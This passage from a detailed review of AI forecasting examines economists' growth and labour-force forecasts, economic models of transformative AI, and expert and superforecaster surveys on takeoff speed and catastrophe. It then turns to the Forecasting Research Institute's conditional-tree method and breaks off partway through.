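Leaving the labour force is also different from losing a job. Someone who loses his job but keeps looking for another is still in the labour force, while someone who retires early because her shares have risen sharply has left it by choice. The survey's unemployment forecasts can be used to adjust roughly for people who are out of work but still looking. Economists expected unemployment in 2050 of 5% with slow progress and 6% with rapid progress. The share of adults with jobs would then be 59.2% × 0.95 = 56.2% with slow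 progress and 55.0% × 0.94 = 51.7% with rapid progress, a gap of about 12 million people.

All these estimates use medians and are very uncertain. At the typical economist's 10th percentile for rapid progress, 45.5%, the labour force would be 37 million people smaller than under the median forecast for slow progress. At the 90th percentile, 61.0%, it would be larger than under that forecast.

### Why growth stays near 3.5%

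In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and runs a business as well as a competent chief executive. Surprisingly, economists expect this to add only about one percentage point to growth. Karger and colleagues used a language model, with human checks, to sort respondents' written explanations.

Economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity because firms had to reorganise around them. The economists' other forecasts are consistent with this. Even with rapid AI progress, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024.

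Slow diffusion explains the 2030 forecast well, since that forecast covers years before the scenario is fully in place, but it is a weaker explanation for 2050. Economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by then, and a technology that takes thirty years to spread should still be raising growth in the late 2040s. The comparison with electricity is also weakest for AI this capable, because an AI that can manage a company could do much of the reorganising itself, if owners and regulators let it.

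So the 2050 forecast has to depend more on bottlenecks, which limit output even after AI has spread. Some respondents pointed to energy, chips and the years it takes to build a data centre, and others to work that still needs people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, AI replaces all of it, and GDP rises by only 19%.

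The result depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of output for another, which economists measure with an elasticity, σ. Suppose half of all inputs become free and unlimited while the other half stay as they were. In the standard formula, for values of σ below one, output is multiplied by

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Output rises by 19% if σ is 0.2, meaning the economy needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, and doubles if σ is 0.5. Over twenty years, a 19% gain adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, while a doubling adds about 3.5. The smaller figure is close to the one-point gap between the economists' rapid and unconditional forecasts for 2050. Few respondents will have done this calculation, but their forecasts look like those of people who believe in tight bottlenecks.

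The rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in any home or factory, so physical labour shouldn't be much of a bottleneck. Economists took the robots into account to some extent, and expected the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8% by 2050. They expected the share in care and service jobs to grow to 57%. That makes sense if people keep wanting other people to look after them, but much less if they'd accept a good, cheap machine.

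An ageing population and lower immigration also limit GDP growth by slowing the growth of the workforce in every scenario. Rapid AI progress adds to the slowdown, with labour force participation falling from 59.3% in 2030 to 55.0% in 2050. That fall alone takes about 0.4 points a year off GDP growth. Economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year in the rapid scenario, half a point faster than GDP, so some of AI's gains would come as less work instead of more output.

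Economists also mentioned trade wars, social unrest and policy responses to job losses, and a few raised the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of these factors.

### Whether past data anchored the forecasters

The forecasts may also be so close to the historical record because the survey displayed past values of each outcome prominently next to the questions. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Karger and colleagues accept that their respondents may have relied too heavily on the displayed history.

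We can't tell from the forecasts whether the charts anchored respondents' answers. An unconditional forecast of 2.5% next to a chart ending at 2.4% is consistent with anchoring, but economists also cited historical averages as a reason for their forecasts, and using those averages is sound practice for most economic questions. The organisers could easily have tested for anchoring by hiding the charts from a random half of the respondents and comparing the answers. Anchoring is most worrying under rapid progress, because history is a poorer guide to a world with AI that nobody has experienced.

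A second survey provides a partial check on the main one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, answered a shortened version of the questions in February and early March 2026. Its 231 experts included computer scientists, whom the main survey didn't recruit as a group. LEAP's members thought rapid progress more likely. The median economist gave it a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and the median AI expert gave it 23%, compared with 15%. Karger and colleagues think LEAP's later date may explain some of the difference, because beliefs about AI may have shifted over the winter, but the two panels also contain different people.

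The conditional forecasts of LEAP's economists barely differed from those in the main survey. With rapid progress, LEAP's economists expected growth of 3.0% in 2030 and 4.0% in 2050, compared with 3.3% and 3.5% in the main survey, and both groups expected participation of 55.0% in 2050. Computer scientists' forecasts differed more, with growth of 5.5% and participation of 50.0%.

This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on who happened to take part. It is little evidence about whether anchoring affected them, because if LEAP's members saw the same historical data, it could have influenced their forecasts in the same way.

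LEAP's economists also gave the same unconditional growth forecast for 2030, 2.5%, although they thought rapid progress was twice as likely. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario, with growth of 2.0%, to the rapid one, with 3.3%, raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. So anyone who expects rapid AI progress to have modest effects can change their mind about its likelihood without changing their growth forecast much.

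### Getting the forecast from a model

Economists can put assumptions about AI into a model and calculate what would follow, instead of asking people to predict it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this for the years up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They published it through the Anthropic Institute, a research group at the AI company Anthropic.

Their model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as one review. Labour or capital performs each instance, whichever is cheaper, and AI makes capital cheaper for a growing number of them. The user sets how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how far it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more settings control how hard it is for displaced workers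 to find jobs in other occupations. The model projects GDP, wages and unemployment over time.

Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI if change is modest, and 8.3% higher if change is substantial. In the substantial scenario, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it because adoption lags. With extreme change, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%.

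The model's 15% and the panel's 3.3% measure different things. The 15% is the growth rate in 2030, with nearly all of the acceleration coming after 2027, while the 3.3% is the panel's median forecast of average growth over five years. In the model, GDP after five years is 32% higher than it would be without AI. If growth without AI would be 2% a year, that implies average growth of nearly 8%, which is still more than twice the panel's median and above the typical economist's 90th percentile of 5.5%.

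Five years of growth at the 3.3% the panel expects with rapid progress, instead of the 2.0% it expects with slow progress, would make GDP about 6.5% larger. The economists' rapid scenario therefore raises output by 2030 slightly less than the model's substantial scenario does.

Most of the remaining gap comes from what each scenario assumes. The panel's rapid scenario describes what AI can do and leaves respondents to forecast how much firms use it, while the model's extreme scenario already includes widespread use. An economist could accept every equation in the model and still forecast 3.3% because she expects firms to adopt AI more slowly than that scenario assumes.

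Assumptions about robots should have had the opposite effect, leading the panel to forecast more growth than the model. The panel's scenario includes very capable robots, while Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their model stops at 2030.

Bottlenecks also matter. The model sets σ at 0.5, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below one to above one, while other recent work assumes an even lower value. They also leave out several of the panel's concerns, including political conflict, catastrophes and the possibility that mass unemployment reduces spending and so slows the economy further. Respondents could include all of these in their forecasts, but nobody can see how much weight they gave each one.

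In the same paper, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would be able to do eight increasingly difficult cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. Unlike the panel, these respondents weren't asked for a growth forecast. Korinek and colleagues instead ran the model with the median answers. In the results, 2030 GDP was 8% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and cognitive employment was 4% lower.

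Spread over five years, 8% is about 1.5 extra points of growth a year. In the other survey, members of the public were asked about growth directly, and their unconditional forecast was 2.4%, the same as the recent average. The samples and dates differ, and running a model on median answers doesn't give the same result as running it on each person's answers and taking the median. Even so, people's answers seem to imply much larger effects when they describe AI and a model works out the economics. People may be underestimating what their own beliefs about AI imply, perhaps because of anchoring, or they may sense obstacles that the model leaves out. Asking the same people both sets of questions would help to show which explanation is right.

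Estimates from other models vary widely. RAND, an American research organisation, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely, and finds that annual growth is higher in the second by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. It treats this as an upper bound, since it assumes that the AI is safe and that its deployment succeeds. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the default settings of the GATE model give growth of 23% in 2027, which the model's developers consider extremely unlikely. Much tighter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration in GATE, so the developers added optional settings for other obstacles, such as investors' uncertainty. Building a model makes its assumptions visible, but the builders still have to judge whether the output is believable, using much the same intuitions as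 a forecasting panel.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and propose 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun and that textbook growth theory allows it to cause an explosion in output, but they doubt whether the conditions for that will hold in practice.

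They recommend thinking about people's future wealth before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They bet that most people would give lower forecasts if asked this way. If so, the panel's growth forecasts might be too high instead of too low.

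Moll and Imas list five things that must all be true for double-digit growth:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates
- there are buyers for the extra output and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself improve explosively

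The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues assumes the first, at least for cognitive work. It partly allows for the second, because with σ below one, spending shifts towards whatever AI hasn't made cheap. It leaves out the problems behind the third and fourth.

It doesn't need the fifth. In the model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments, but growth reaches 15% anyway. Moll and Imas could reply that a year of 15% growth while firms hand half of their cognitive work to machines is a one-off jump, and that growth would fall back afterwards. The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether that would happen. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how quickly firms will hand over the work than about the long run.

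Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% is higher than what the panel's economists expected even with rapid AI progress. It is closer to the 2050 forecasts from superforecasters (4.0%), the public (4.5%) and AI experts (5.3%). Because Moll and Imas assume very capable AI, their baseline is best compared with these conditional forecasts rather than the unconditional 2.5%.

They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even with growth of 12% a year, which would completely contradict their baseline, so winning would be weak evidence for it.

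## Asking about acceleration and catastrophe after a milestone

Respondents to the growth survey answered questions about the economy, assuming specific AI capabilities in 2030. An older kind of question assumes only that human-level AI will exist some day, and concerns what happens next to AI and to humanity.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a short questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They thought "human-level" would put some people off, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such AI existing. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within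 two years of that point and within 30 years of it. Finally, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

| | Replies | 50% chance of high-level AI by | Far surpasses humans within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
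| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

All figures are medians except those in the last column. The pooled 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups because people from the artificial general intelligence conferences sent 42% of the replies. Those conferences attract researchers committed to building general AI, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to what the field thought. Comparing the groups is more useful. Their 50% dates are within ten years of one another, but their answers about the following 30 years range from 50% to 90%.

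### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked similar questions of much larger samples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's third survey, from autumn 2023, and compares it with those from 2016 and 2022. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The milestone was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

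To keep the survey short, the organisers put each question about what follows the milestone to a random subset of about 300 people. In one question, they described an argument and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The organisers also asked for the chance of explosive technological progress, and of AI vastly better than humans, by a given time after the milestone.

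| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress 2 years after | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Feedback argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

These answers barely changed in seven years, although the researchers' timelines shortened. They gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in the second, and by 2047 in the third, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Taken at face value, a year of rapid progress led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner without much changing their views about its consequences.

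A less flattering explanation is that most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 20% while many individual answers move around it. The answer to the feedback question is also a band 20 points wide. And respondents may not have had a definite world in mind. When the organisers asked others in the sample when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, instead of every *task*, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Grace and colleagues point out that the two events are nearly the same, and they don't know what accounts for the gap. If changing one word can move the forecast date by decades, people told to assume the milestone are probably assuming quite different things.

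The questions about catastrophe have similar problems. Assuming human-level AI, the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction a median chance of 5% and a mean of 9%, down from a mean of 14% the year before. The mean is close to the 6% and 8% from Müller and Bostrom's two groups of published AI researchers a decade earlier. But when the organisers asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, without assuming human-level AI, the mean was 16%. Dropping the assumption should lower the probability if most of the danger comes from AI that capable. The format probably explains the difference, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the first question and considered a single disaster in the second.

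A narrower question, about humans causing the same disaster by failing to control advanced AI, had a median answer of 10%, while the broader question, which covers every cause, had a median of 5%. Different people answered the two questions, but with hundreds in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. We can therefore learn little from a five-point gap between a conditional and an unconditional forecast of catastrophe unless the questions differ only in the condition.

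### What a threefold acceleration means

In August 2025, METR published a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that replaced the vague milestone and the vague explosion with more specific ones. Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine learning research. METR acknowledges that these eight don't represent AI experts in general.

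The outcome was a threefold acceleration in effective compute, a concept from earlier forecasting models. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. She expected algorithms to improve, and converted that improvement into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE later took a similar approach.

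METR measures the growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one as the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model with the algorithms they had at the time. METR assumes they would have about three months to adapt to the larger budget. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

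"Threefold" refers to the growth rate, which makes the threshold higher than it sounds. Suppose effective compute grew fourfold every year from 2018 to 2024, for a total factor of 4⁶ = 4,096. At three times that rate, the same growth would take two years, which means growing 64-fold a year (64² = 4,096). A year of the old progress would then take four months.

This is hard to judge because someone has to decide when two very different models have "the same performance". Earlier research often used a model's accuracy at predicting text, but that misses much of what developers now add after the initial training, including the methods behind reasoning models. METR's question therefore imagines a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other investigations. The panel would then estimate how much extra computing power old algorithms would have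 needed to produce the same value. Two careful panels could easily give answers that differ by a large factor, though a change as big as the one in the question might be obvious anyway.

The two-year period had to end before 2029, so it had to begin before 2027, which was also the deadline for the milestones. An AI system that arrived just before then would have very little time to produce the acceleration. In the fourfold example, if the first year were ordinary, the second would need 1,024-fold growth, which is five times the usual rate instead of three. A forecaster who was sure that AI researchers would triple the pace of progress, but only a year or two after they arrived, should have given a low probability. The pilot's numbers are therefore partly forecasts of how soon acceleration would follow a milestone.

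### How far the milestones moved the forecasters

Without any condition, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. METR concludes that seeing such a result would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration, and the gap between the medians does shrink from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters, whose median rose from 8%. The experts' median started at 20% and barely changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on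 advanced AI, gives the pilot's unconditional medians and then says the forecasters' estimates increased to 18% under this condition, which is true only of the superforecasters.

The experts' extra half point may not mean much. With eight people, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers in order, so one person changing a forecast by one percentage point can produce it. The superforecasters' rise from 8% to 18% is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the two middle answers out of ten. METR calls some of its medians fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Two groups can also have the same median while their members disagree as much as before.

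The other two conditions did less to bring the groups together. The RE-Bench score hardly moved either group because many participants already expected it. One called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Under the expert-panel condition, in which a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

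That scepticism has at least two possible explanations. Superforecasters might doubt that the panel would be right, or they might believe the panel but expect a shortage of computing power to hold progress back anyway. Adding a condition that AI has actually replaced human researchers at the leading companies would distinguish between these explanations. If the superforecasters' answers then rose to match the experts', the disagreement would be about how much to trust a panel.

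*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the pilot's 8–20% forecast among the best evidence for acceleration. That seems generous, since only 18 people made the forecast and they thought acceleration by 2029 was unlikely, although 20% is high for something so drastic. Newer items on the list are more relevant to the milestones. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made them roughly four times as productive, which is probably too high. Anthropic also reported that the model beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours. That is about a working week, so the month-long milestone is roughly four times as long, and an open-ended project may be messier than a benchmark task.

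### Why the gap over catastrophe stayed open

For its question about extreme effects on society, METR wanted events that would indicate extremely rapid growth or extreme instability, whatever form either took. It chose four, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and sudden changes in energy consumption. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each a chance below 0.5%.

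Both groups' forecasts rose considerably when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but they did not converge. METR found that the relative increases were similar. If an expert starts at 18% and a superforecaster at 0.4%, and the condition doubles both forecasts, they end up at 36% and 0.8%. The gap grows from about 18 percentage points to 35, while the expert's probability is still 45 times the superforecaster's. The two agree about how much acceleration matters relative to their earlier forecasts, but their original disagreement remains.

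The participants' written explanations suggest that the gap reflects disagreement both about whether a threefold acceleration implies artificial general intelligence and about what such AI would do. The experts expected massive changes in energy use, while sceptical superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and thought people would intervene. Doubling energy consumption in a year would mean building and fuelling as much capacity as the world now has, so the physical objection has some force whatever one thinks of AI. It has much less force against a COVID-level disaster, because that would not require building anything.

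METR could have removed the first disagreement by telling forecasters to assume artificial general intelligence outright. It could also have asked about less extreme versions of the events, such as energy consumption growing by 20% in a year. If experts and superforecasters still gave very different forecasts for those, physical limits would not be the main reason.

The survey format may also have contributed. People find very small probabilities hard to express. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when respondents saw example odds for other rare events. Superforecasters have a lot of practice with such numbers, so the format may affect them less than it affects most people.

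The pilot had only 18 participants, so it cannot show what AI experts or skilled forecasters in general believe, and a gap of a few points between its medians is not meaningful. A gap between 18% and 0.5%, repeated across four events, is too large for one or two unusual participants to explain. It could still reflect how METR and the institute chose the experts, since people may take up forecasting AI progress because they expect it to be dramatic. METR recommended understanding the disagreement before running a larger survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later round of its LEAP survey, on how the growing use of AI will affect AI research and the leading companies.

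### Dating the next milestone

Forecasters can also predict how long the next step will take, instead of whether it will happen by a deadline. In the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training would not grow after that. They then estimated when three further milestones would follow.

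| | Median date (80% interval) | Years to the next milestone without AI help (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and cheaper | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
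| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 |

The third column shows how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone with fixed hardware and no help from AI. The speed-up is how many weeks of this unaided progress a company with AI makes in one week. It applies only to software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI.

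The dates come from dividing the unaided time by the speed-up, while allowing the speed-up to rise along the way. If it rises exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, then H years of unaided work take

T = H × (1 − a/b) / (a × ln(b/a))

For the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher, this gives 19 × 0.9 / (25 × 2.303) ≈ 0.3 years, and for the final step, 95 × 0.875 / (250 × 2.079) ≈ 0.16 years. Both match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The calculation gives 0.4 years for the first step, but the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the simulated median to 0.3. In total, 118 years of unaided research take about a year. The three medians add up to slightly less because each step has a small chance of taking very long.

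### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first multiplier, 5, by listing ways a research team could use unlimited fast coding. The team could temporarily give all its computing power to its most promising project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on faulty ones (1.2 to 2) and design richer ones (1.1 to 1.5). But AI coders that are copies of one another might share blind spots (a factor of 0.8 to 1). Multiplying these gives 5.8, which they lowered to 5, a figure they call a guess.

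The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They preferred two other estimates, 26 and 24, and were surprised that these were so close. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends' median answer was that better research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, would make a company 3.25 times as fast if its researchers were all as good as its best rather than its median. The same answer explains the increase from 25 to 250, since a superintelligent researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is a little over 10.

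The unaided times are even less certain. The 19-year figure assumes that it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best researcher. That second step multiplies total research by 1.5. Two further jumps of the same size would each multiply it by 1.5 again, bringing the total to 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years, or 19 more. If matching the best researcher took 1 extra year instead of 5, the answer would be 2.3 years. If it took 25, the answer would be nearly 400. Almost all of the published interval therefore comes from one judgement about the gap between the median researcher and the best one.

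The underlying dispute is about a quantity that economists call the returns to research, r. Each doubling of the total research effort doubles the productivity of AI researchers r times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains why progress speeds up only if r is above 1. The value of r is lower because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. It also falls as software approaches the limits of what is possible on given hardware.

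In Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case, 50% more research makes AI researchers about five times as productive, which implies an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022, and he later lowered it to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that experiments need. With r that low, the explosion would soon die out.

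Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher number by arguing that Davidson's main measure understates progress. It tracks how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results, but they think new algorithms can also do things that old ones could not do with any amount of computing power. That's plausible, but they admit that gains of this second kind are harder to measure, so whether a forecaster chooses 1 or 4 can depend largely on how sceptical they already were.

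They have a better answer to the objection that any task AI can't speed up will cap the whole process. On that view, if running experiments takes half of the time and never gets faster, research can never go more than twice as fast. But an AI that chose experiments ten times as informative would need fewer of them to make the same progress. The limit on the speedup then depends on how much better than people AI can become at choosing experiments.

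The published intervals leave out some of this uncertainty because the simulation varied the unaided times but treated the speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 as known. It also left out growth in computing power, which would make takeoff faster. A few professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave slower estimates for the first two steps, with medians of 0.55 years and 1 year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years for each. Even on the forecasters' estimates, a superintelligent researcher would arrive in well under two years.

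### What Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, some of the dates in its story no longer matched its forecasters' own estimates. The story has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, four months before their median. In December 2025 they added a warning to the forecast that it relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and replaced it with a new model that covers both timelines and takeoff.

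*TasteVal* (2026) tests the research taste of AI systems against that of human experts, and reports that the speed of takeoff in the new model is highly sensitive to how quickly this skill improves. It expresses taste as a multiplier on computing power, since someone who chooses better experiments gets more from the same machines. The multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points that an AI system gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. Although this is a considerably better basis for an estimate than asking eight friends, applying it to takeoff assumes that taste improves at the same rate in real frontier research as it does on the test, and the paper calls the results naive extrapolations.

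### Comparing the answers

The three kinds of forecast can be checked against one another on some points. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growing computing power and half to software. If a superhuman coder makes software progress five times as fast and the other half continues as before, overall progress is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 times as fast. On their numbers, the coder alone would produce METR's threefold acceleration. METR's month-long milestone covers open-ended research as well as coding, so it should make the acceleration even more likely. Yet the pilot's median forecasts were only 18% and 20.5%. If the milestone arrives early in 2027, the deadline can't explain much of that difference, because Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast far greater speed-ups within months.

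We can't tell from the pilot which part of Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument its participants would reject. They might think that coding matters less, that r is lower, or that the hypothetical panel would be hard to convince. Anyone can replace the 5 or the 19 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast and see how the dates change, but the forecast contains little information about how many well-informed people would accept those numbers.

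In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after machines could do every task. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect progress from a superhuman AI researcher, a lesser milestone, to superintelligence to take about nine months. The AI Impacts surveys show that their view was far from typical and that the typical view had been stable since 2016. The surveys don't show what researchers based their answers on, and few respondents can have spent long on one question among dozens.

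An undated question also stays usable however long human-level AI takes to arrive, which is why AI Impacts could repeat its questions for seven years. The conditions set by METR and by Kokotajlo and Lifland include dates, so those forecasts would need revising if the milestones came late.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's method also forecasts only capabilities. It could in principle be extended by estimating how long a superintelligence would take to double energy production or how long a government would take to respond, but the inputs would be much harder to find. For catastrophe, the evidence is still the probabilities people state when asked, which vary with the wording of the question and with who is answering.

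## Building a tree of conditional questions

METR picked its milestones first and then asked forecasters what would follow. People who build a conditional tree start instead with an ultimate question about a distant outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100. They then look for indicator questions about nearer events whose outcomes would change the forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the ultimate question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100, and one indicator question is what the average global temperature will be in 2040.

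Each indicator splits the future into a branch where the event happens and a branch where it doesn't. Later indicators split those branches again, and each path ends in a probability of the ultimate outcome, given what did and didn't happen along that path. Two yes-or-no indicators make four paths, and four indicators make sixteen. An indicator, like a milestone, can be evidence about the outcome without causing it.

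Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so organisers need questions that resolve sooner and are informative about it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such proxies "elusive". Most earlier research had focused on finding accurate forecasters and combining their answers, whereas McCaslin and colleagues wanted to improve the questions.

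### From an interview to a ranked list

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. The ultimate question was whether the world's population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

The first step was to interview 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewers explained conditional trees, asked for the probability of extinction, and then asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise that probability most. Interviewees brainstormed, chose their best idea and gave their probability of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070. Those dates didn't suit people with short timelines well, so the interviewers began letting interviewees choose their own. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable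 questions would receive $1,000.

The institute found its experts through its funder and its own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the median expert in the institute's 2022 tournament put it at 3%. A skewed sample matters less here than in an opinion survey, because the aim was to collect good questions, but it does affect which dangers the questions cover.

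The second step was to turn rough ideas into questions that someone could later resolve. A team of writers drafted several versions of each, looking for cases in which the wording would give the wrong answer, and moved thresholds that made an event almost certain or almost impossible. One expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of administrative life, as a blacklist might, and the response is inadequate. In the finished question, AI systems in some country must do at least one of the following by 2030:

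- freeze the assets of 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- keep 5% of eligible voters out of a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

These thresholds are much easier to check than the original idea, but the inadequate response is no longer a requirement.

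The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to ask about properly, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one. Because the experts were short of time, five colleagues who knew their views well stood in for them. The stand-ins did poorly. On the questions about 2030, their rankings were roughly the opposite of those from the experts who later answered.

In the main survey, the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so each question received only four to six expert answers. Respondents gave the probability of each indicator and the probability of extinction if that indicator occurred. The survey software flagged incoherent answers, which implied that the indicator and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. Respondents often made this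 mistake at first.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

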